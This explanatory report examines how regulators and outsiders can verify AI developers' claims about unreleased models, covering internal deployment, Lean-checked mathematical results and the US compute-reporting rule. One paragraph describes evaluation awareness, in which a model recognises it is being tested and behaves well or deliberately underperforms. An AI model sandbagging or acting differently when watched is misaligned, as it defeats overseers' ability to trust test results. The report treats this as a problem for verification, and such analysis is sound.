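# Verifying AI developers' claims about capabilities they have not released

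## Why claims about unreleased models are hard to check

A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, sells access to some of its models and keeps others to itself. It may use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or prepare training data for the next one. Using a model for the company's own work, before or without releasing it, is called internal deployment. Nobody outside the company can buy or test a model at that stage, so governments and the public learn about it mainly from the developer. California and the European Union already ask developers to report on internal deployment, but Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information developers should give. Even if a developer gave a full report, a regulator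 would still have to find out whether it was true.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newest models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that some components of this research and development are becoming automated, with humans still involved. On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, credited its recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) report that he called it a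 "major factor", while *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) gives the wording as "significant factor".

These statements can both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. The first reason is the phrase "end-to-end", which refers to the whole research cycle. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding then takes 2 days and the whole cycle takes 82, which makes research about 22% faster overall. The overall gain is smaller because experiments still have to wait for computing time and people still have to decide which ones to run.

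AI can also account for a large share of progress without speeding it up. Suppose a laboratory's models gain ten points a year on some index. Ideas get harder to find, and next year the staff alone would manage only six points, but AI tools supply the other four. AI then accounts for 40% of the progress, which most people would call a major factor, even though progress has not accelerated. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking partly about the launch schedule. According to Faisal, Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and a company can release variants faster without its research moving faster. Kavukcuoglu also did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

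The statements agree less on what caused the gains. The news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), reported that the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon is one of the four models whose quality Kavukcuoglu then attributed largely to AI-assisted development. The two statements are compatible, but they offer different explanations of what look like the same gains. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is nearer the truth without the laboratory's own figures on how fast its staff work with and without the tools. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models, but "part" could mean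 a hundredth or a half.

### What release gives outsiders

Outsiders could test Argon itself while Google was still offering it only to selected users. At the end of September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the model on its own intelligence index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it a score of 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the larger class. The firm also measured the cost of each task and found that Argon wrote 62,000 tokens (fragments of text) on average, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Checking Argon therefore did not require general sale, only that someone other than Google had access to the model and chose the questions.

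General release gives outsiders much more evidence about a model. Anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test. Customers use the model on problems its developer never thought of, and they complain in public when it fails. They also choose which models to pay for, and Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) notes that no Gemini model was then among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. All of this is market evidence, meaning what outsiders learn about a model because customers and independent testers can use it. Regulators get this evidence free, and the developer does not control it.

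Releasing a model can also oblige a company to publish information about it. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would issue safety reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had nonetheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Journalists could notice the missing report because the model was public. The pledge covered only public releases, so a stronger model kept inside the company would have required no report, and nobody outside would have noticed that there wasn't one.

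### Four kinds of claim

Developers make claims of four kinds about such models, and the kinds differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

- A claim of ability states that a model can do something: "Our unreleased model can find serious flaws in web browsers."
- A claim of inability states that a model cannot do something, or falls below a danger threshold: "The model cannot give a novice useful help towards a biological weapon."
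- A claim of completeness states that the company has declared everything relevant: "We have no model stronger than the one in this report."
- A claim about pace states how fast a company's models are improving, or how much AI speeds up its research: "AI tools have doubled the speed of our work."

A claim that a model can do something is true if at least one way of running the model gets the result, so one demonstration is enough to prove it. If the company hands over a working attack on a browser, an expert can test the attack without trusting the company. The demonstration may not show whether an employee helped or how many attempts failed first, but these questions concern how well and how independently the model does the task.

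A claim that a model can't do a task is true only if every way of running the model fails, and nobody can try every way. Repeated failures support the claim, but the evidence builds slowly. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 300 straight failures, a success rate of 1% is just about consistent with the results at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran the model a thousand times on the same task should expect about ten successes. The calculation also covers only the prompts and tools that the testers used, so it can't rule out success with a better method found later.

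A claim that a company has declared all its models is also a claim that something doesn't exist, but checking it means searching the company's computers instead of testing a model's behaviour. Finding one undeclared model would disprove the claim, but honest disclosures about the declared models can't confirm it, because a company hiding a model could make the same disclosures. A regulator can narrow the search by asking only about models above a certain size, as the United States did with its 2023 threshold for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), but it must still establish that no model above the threshold has gone undeclared.

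To show that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before, one needs scores from both periods on a common scale. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data to make such an estimate at the developer Anthropic. To show that AI caused the improvement, one also needs to know what the same staff would have achieved without AI. An inspector can't look that up in the company's records, because even the company has to estimate it and may honestly get it wrong.

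### What a check has to establish

When a regulator receives a test result for an unreleased model, the result supports the company's claim only if five conditions are true.

The tested model must be the one in use. Developers save many copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and testers may not receive the one in use. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". The difference may well have been trivial, but only xAI could know. The company also added a fixed safety prompt and input filters to the version it sold to programmers. Such safeguards change a model's effective abilities, and a company's own researchers may well use the model without them.

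The evidence for a claim must also be complete. The company could have tested a weaker related model, skipped an alarming subject, or run five tests and reported only three. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that would make such gaps easier to see: how each internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few benchmarks of AI research work, and its share of the computing the company uses to run models internally. The last looks the most useful for verification because the shares must add up to 100%. If the declared models account for only a small part of the total, an inspector can ask about the rest.

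The testers must also have tried hard enough. Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance in a test, including prompts, tools, further training and computing time. It can change scores a lot, which is why Artificial Analysis attaches an effort setting to each score. A post on the Alignment Forum, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all elicit too little, so that they underestimate their models, and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. This is awkward for a regulator because a developer that wants a low score can stop elicitation early without falsifying anything.

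A reliable test also requires the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change its behaviour. If a model behaves well or performs poorly because it recognises the test, the result is misleading, however careful the testers are. Google DeepMind's Argon report includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chemical and biological assessment. More effort by testers won't necessarily solve the problem, because an elaborate test may be easier to recognise.

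Finally, the company must report the results faithfully, and correct numbers alone are not enough. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly the company claims, what it actually tested, and whether the test supports the claim. In the guide's example, companies and commentators often treat success on math olympiad problems as evidence of general reasoning, though the test covers only olympiad problems. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things that an evaluation report should state: who the auditors were, what they covered, what method they used, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed it. Most of the existing reports it examined omitted crucial parts of this information, including conflicts of interest and the level of access to the model.

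These requirements matter more for some claims than for others. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. It is therefore often the main worry when a regulator checks a claim that a model lacks an ability, and hardly a concern when the claim is that the model has one.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their unreleased models can do, so a regulator cannot correct their claims simply by discounting them.

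Investors pay for expected progress, and talented researchers want to work where progress is happening. This pressure is strongest on a company that has fallen behind. In July 2026 Axios reported low morale at Google DeepMind, which some sources blamed on a sense of being one step behind competitors. The head of a lab in that position has a strong incentive to tell a financial newspaper that the lab's models now help build their successors. This does not show that Kavukcuoglu exaggerated, but he had nothing to lose by making the statement.

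Developers have equally ordinary reasons to understate their unreleased capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a company divides its computing could reveal a new training run to rivals well before release, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push those rivals to hurry. Admitting that models work for long stretches without supervision could attract regulators and bad publicity. The researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence. This addresses the concern about rivals reasonably well but, as they concede, not the fear of regulation, since the regulator may receive the details. They reply that finding a dangerous practice early is in the developer's own interest, which is true of a prudent developer but less obviously true of one that is racing its rivals.

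A statement is more credible when it runs against the interest of whoever makes it, and neither of Google DeepMind's statements does. "No significant acceleration" is reassuring in a safety report, and "major factor" is an impressive claim to make to the Financial Times. Both statements may be sincere. Publishing the October report still helped, because without it readers would have had nothing to compare with the November interview.

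### How many published claims outsiders can check

Claims about released models can be hard to check too. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether outsiders can validate developers' public claims using only the information released alongside them. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field rubric designed to capture whether someone else could reproduce each claim. Only about 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The failures came mostly from ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

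Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if it were a random draw, the true share could lie about ten percentage points to either side. An unverifiable claim may also be true. Still, a larger study with a different method suggests a similar pattern. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that accompany models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support than the rest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies' percentages for good support are not directly comparable, because a claim can have decent support on paper and still be impossible to reproduce.

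Chaudhury's list of failures matters more here than the headline figure. Developers could fix the first two by writing more carefully, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to help them do so. Better writing does not fix the third, lack of access, which affects every claim about a model that stays inside the company.

### Gains that send no market signal

One might argue that none of this is urgent, because AI changes the world only as people adopt it, which happens slowly and visibly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a careful version of that premise. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of the effects. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient in the meantime.

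On this view, verification matters more, if anything, because institutions adapt to what they can observe, such as a new product, a fall in prices, a run of complaints, or a competitor that suddenly does the work with half the staff. If a developer uses a gain in capability only for its own research, outsiders see none of these signs until the research produces something, and by then the developer may be several models further on. This view treats the automation of AI research as a serious possibility, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. Observers disagree about how seriously to take it. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who see today's use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Evidence of how much of the research the models do, and how much faster it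 goes, would help to decide between them, but most of that evidence is inside the companies.

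## Mathematical results from unreleased models

A mathematical proof, like a working attack on a browser, can demonstrate an unreleased model's ability because outsiders can check it without access to the model. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published hundreds of results in this form, many from models they had not released.

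### What Lean checks

Checking is still slow when a proof runs to hundreds of pages of machine-written argument, so the companies often publish a second version for Lean, a proof checker. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct. An author writes the theorem and each step of the proof in Lean's formal language, which a computer can follow. Whether a person or a model wrote the steps, Lean accepts the proof only if each one follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a short list of permitted axioms.

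Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3. The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the formal version is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because Lean would accept a correct proof of something trivial. Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), worries more about this kind of error than about bugs in Lean.

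The Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. In October OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that the papers came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did. The check can also be hard to run. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the check depended partly on the company's help.

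### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the four-dimensional sphere is the analogous surface in five-dimensional space. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, meaning without kinks in either direction. OpenAI disproved it in papers dated 4 December 2026. One counterexample is enough, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem supplies one. In its six papers, OpenAI also argues, for instance, that infinitely many such "exotic" spheres exist. The Lean theorem doesn't cover these further claims, so mathematicians have to check them by reading the papers.

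Outsiders could start work on the files within a day. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared the formal statement with the conjecture and scanned 327,902 lines of Lean code without running them. The scan found no skipped steps or added axioms in the proof. A public build report cited by GeekRadar records that Lean accepted the theorem.

None of this evidence shows who or what produced the proofs. OpenAI credits the papers to an internal model that it does not name. The Lean files could be identical if OpenAI had used one of its public models, or if a team of topologists had supplied the main idea. A regulator can therefore accept that the theorem is proved and still know very little about the model.

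### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each join three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, states that there is a constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. Lance Fortnow gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as 2^(*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)), apart from constants and smaller factors. The exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any *c* above zero the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps.

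Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so any speedup appears only on larger inputs. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The result is major for theory, but a regulator would be wrong to take it as a sign that OpenAI can now solve practical problems faster. Szeider also checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

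Fortnow reports that within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler proof. Anyone who understands one of these proofs can confirm that the hypothesis is false without relying on Lean or OpenAI's word.

### "No human input"

Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on 27 October, also with a Lean version. The company says that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and that Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Lean can confirm the theorem, but not the company's account of how the proof was produced.

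The phrase "no human input" is unclear. Somebody presumably chose the problem and wrote a prompt, so it probably means that nobody intervened after that. But prompts vary enormously in how much help they provide. "Decide whether this hypothesis is true" leaves all the work to the model, while "Find a fast algorithm, and try these techniques" implies that such an algorithm exists and suggests how to find it.

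The other details have similar gaps. The 14 million tokens could be the count for one successful run or for every run together. If the model made a hundred attempts of that size and one worked, the total was a hundred times higher and the success rate was 1%. It is unclear from "core algorithm" how much of the finished proof came later. "Internal Claude research model" is too vague to connect the result with any model that Anthropic has described elsewhere. The date matters because OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, so a model that had the algorithm on the 16th can't have taken the idea from it. A company can make such a date checkable by publishing a cryptographic commitment on the day, which is a short fingerprint of the file that can later be used to prove the file hasn't changed.

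An inspector with access to the model could test the main claim quite cheaply by giving the same checkpoint the same prompt again, with no internet connection. A checkpoint saved before the refutations appeared can't have memorised them. If one run in ten succeeds, there is only about a 4% chance that thirty runs would all fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the price of 1 to 20 million tokens at very roughly $100 to $1,000, so at similar prices thirty runs would cost $30,000 at most. Anthropic's account is plausible, since a rival's model reached a similar result in the same month, but without a rerun it rests on the company's word. Cryptographic proofs would show which model produced an answer, but not what Anthropic's staff had put into the prompt.

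A dispute in September showed why the human contribution matters. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published an account of his own progress with Levent Alpöge and of his dealings with OpenAI. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians, and Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI had put its results into Lean, but Lean checks whether a proof is correct and cannot show where it came from.

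### Lattice cryptography and the outside panel

Lattice cryptography protects secrets using problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to resist future quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts from universities and industry.

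The main paper proves that a quantum computer could solve certain problems on structured lattices in *n*^O(log *n*) steps, far fewer than an exponential-time algorithm would need when *n* is large. Two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices of this kind. Anthropic concluded that the attack was no practical threat to them, and the panel made its own estimate. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the attack's advantage at large *n* doesn't carry over. The panel expects the attack to improve, however. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm the attack's running time, but it can't replace the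 panel's assessment of whether encryption is safe.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. CIRG counts the results on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence of security. But part of that evidence is a failed search, so its strength depends on how much effort went into the search. The panel urged AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. For now, outsiders can check the attack that Anthropic found much more thoroughly than the searches that found nothing.

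### How many attempts failed

Companies usually publish successes, and a list of successes is little evidence of how reliable a model is. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

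OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. This rate is very high for open research problems, but someone who read only the 722 papers would have guessed a much higher one. OpenAI included the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

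Selective reporting is less of a concern when outsiders choose the problems. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians had set in their own fields, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Readers therefore knew how many problems the model had attempted and that OpenAI had not chosen them.

### The 2025 Olympiad and the o3 score

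The same uncertainties had come up with easier mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI posted the proofs online, so anyone could check them. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it, but that the organisers could not validate the methods, including how much computing AI companies had used, whether people had been involved, and whether the results could be reproduced.

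Outsiders could check less of an earlier claim. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly private. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch AI tested it, it scored about 10%.

The two figures came from different tests of different systems. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time per problem and better surrounding software, and noted that the problem set had changed from 180 problems to 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on another benchmark, reported that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's.

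The 25% score was therefore probably accurate for the system OpenAI ran, but misleading to anyone who expected to buy that system. The higher figure may have been more useful to a regulator interested in internal deployment, because a company can run an expensive setup for its own research that it would never sell. But outsiders had to take the figure on trust because they could not see the answers behind it. By the time Epoch AI could run its test, the available model was no longer the one OpenAI had described.

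### A floor and no ceiling

A published proof establishes only a minimum for what a company can do, which is that by a certain date it had a system that could reach this result, perhaps with human help. The 94% of problems that OpenAI's model did not fully solve in October don't establish a maximum, because more effort might have solved some of them. The published results took an average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing.

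The company also chooses which results to show, and sometimes has good reason to withhold the most important ones. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are separate from the lattice results. The companies are sensibly withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but this leaves the public with no way to check the claim. If the weaknesses allow a practical attack, the companies could decrypt a message that an outsider had encrypted with a fresh key, which would prove that the attack works without revealing how. No such demonstration is possible if the weaknesses are only theoretical. The US government is in a better position to check because the companies reported the weaknesses to it, but it also depended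 on them to come forward.

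## The US rule on reporting large training runs, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest training runs. The voluntary pledges that AI developers made that July had covered only public releases, but the order's requirement began with training, so it also applied to models that a company planned to use only internally.

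### What companies had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), are trained on broad data, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can be sure before training how well a model will perform at such tasks. The order therefore set provisional thresholds based on the number of computing operations used in training, which a company can calculate in advance. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

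Companies above the reporting threshold had to describe their current and planned training, state who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. But the order did not require them to run such tests during that period, so a company that had run none had no results to report. A company that had made little effort to elicit its model's capabilities could also report a reassuring result.

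Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% of full speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, it takes 29 days.

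The government could roughly check the two kinds of report against each other. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of full speed, could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a quarter. If its owner declared no large training run, the government could ask how the cluster had been used. The owner might have a legitimate explanation, since companies also use clusters to serve customers and run small experiments.

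### The proposed quarterly rule

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys strategic industries, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), under which a company would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

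A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to declare would have had to confirm this in writing in each of the next seven quarters, thereby claiming that its reporting was complete.

BIS estimated that complying would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It counted between zero and 15 companies above the thresholds, and noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed mostly at future models. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work. At an assumed $200 an hour, the whole industry would spend $1 million a year. By comparison, one 10^26 run takes roughly 70 million hours on a chip like Nvidia's H100, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

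### What the government could check

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on preparing industry for national defence. To check what companies report, the President may subpoena information, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, according to the Federal Register notice.

The proposed rule itself let BIS check reports only by corresponding with the company. BIS could return an incomplete report, which the company would have to correct within 14 days, and ask follow-up questions, which it would have to answer within seven. Correspondence can reveal gaps and contradictions, but not a false figure that is consistent with the rest of the report. To detect one, BIS would have had to use its statutory powers and compare the report with the company's computing logs or with physical checks on its chips. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so a company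 that falsified a figure would have risked prosecution even without routine inspections.

BIS also promised to keep the reports confidential, as the Act generally requires. Companies might have been less frank without confidentiality, but it kept outside researchers from comparing a company's report with its public statements.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. BIS had not finalized its rule by then and appears not to have done so since. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could require the reports again without an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order from the Trump administration that instead expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models and does not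 license them.

### From operations to capability

A threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense only if the number of operations indicates what a model can do. The inference has four steps.

1. Count the operations. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations.
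2. Infer how well the model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token. Its average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss. If the method stays the same, more operations lower the loss by an amount that researchers can forecast quite well.
3. Infer general ability from the loss. Models that predict text better have usually also been better at mathematics, programming and other tasks.
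4. Infer danger from general ability. A model that is good at science and programming in general is more likely to be able to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

A reporting rule also takes lower training compute as a sign that a model is less capable. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the government treats the model as not dangerous enough to report, and so in effect accepts an untested claim that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

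### Better training methods

The second step holds only while the training method stays the same, and methods improve quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years. The requirement would fall below 10^25, the threshold in European law, after log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months, and would be about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

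The rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls is uncertain. At threefold a year, the fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 takes about 25 months, which is still fast compared with the time governments take to write and amend rules. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would need about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026.

Progress may also speed up suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. The curve combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs, so it can't show by itself that efficiency improved seven times faster. However,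 a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) believes that efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Pretraining loss does not register the result. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives figures for four OpenAI models on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

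| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower, so a regulator who ranked these models by loss would have put the strongest one second.

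These figures are a stronger objection to using loss as a measure than to using compute, because reinforcement learning also takes operations and BIS's definition of training expressly included it. A count of all training operations would still mislead if an operation in reinforcement learning adds more ability than one in pretraining. Outsiders can't tell from these four models whether it does, because OpenAI has not published their operation counts.

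### Computing at use, distillation and split runs

Because the thresholds counted only training operations, a company could also report a model accurately and then get much better results from it by letting it work longer on each problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter used. If the Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis used 500 billion parameters for each token, its 14 million tokens took about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one seven-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. Even 10,000 agents writing that much each would use about 0.14% of the threshold.

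Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A company might use 3 × 10^26 operations to train the large model and 2 × 10^25 to train the small one, which may then do many tasks nearly as well as the large one. The order would have covered the large model but not the small one. The government would at least have known that the company had the large model, but that would have helped little if a different company had trained the small one on outputs it had bought from the large one.

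The wording of the thresholds also matters when a company trains a model in stages. The order counted the operations used to train a model, while BIS's proposal counted those in a "training run". Suppose a company trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 operations each. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the order's threshold, but the company could argue that it conducted three separate runs, each below BIS's threshold. BIS could have replied that its broad definition of training covered all three together. A company might train in stages for reasons other than evading the rule. In the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining from earlier checkpoints.

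### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). This suggests that the 10^26 reporting threshold already misses important models. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same about the models on X and, according to backslashN, clarified there that the totals include reinforcement learning.

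In response, Nesov lowered a public guess at how many chips Anthropic used to train its Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov adjusted the assumptions to fit what the company had said, so the new figure isn't independent confirmation.

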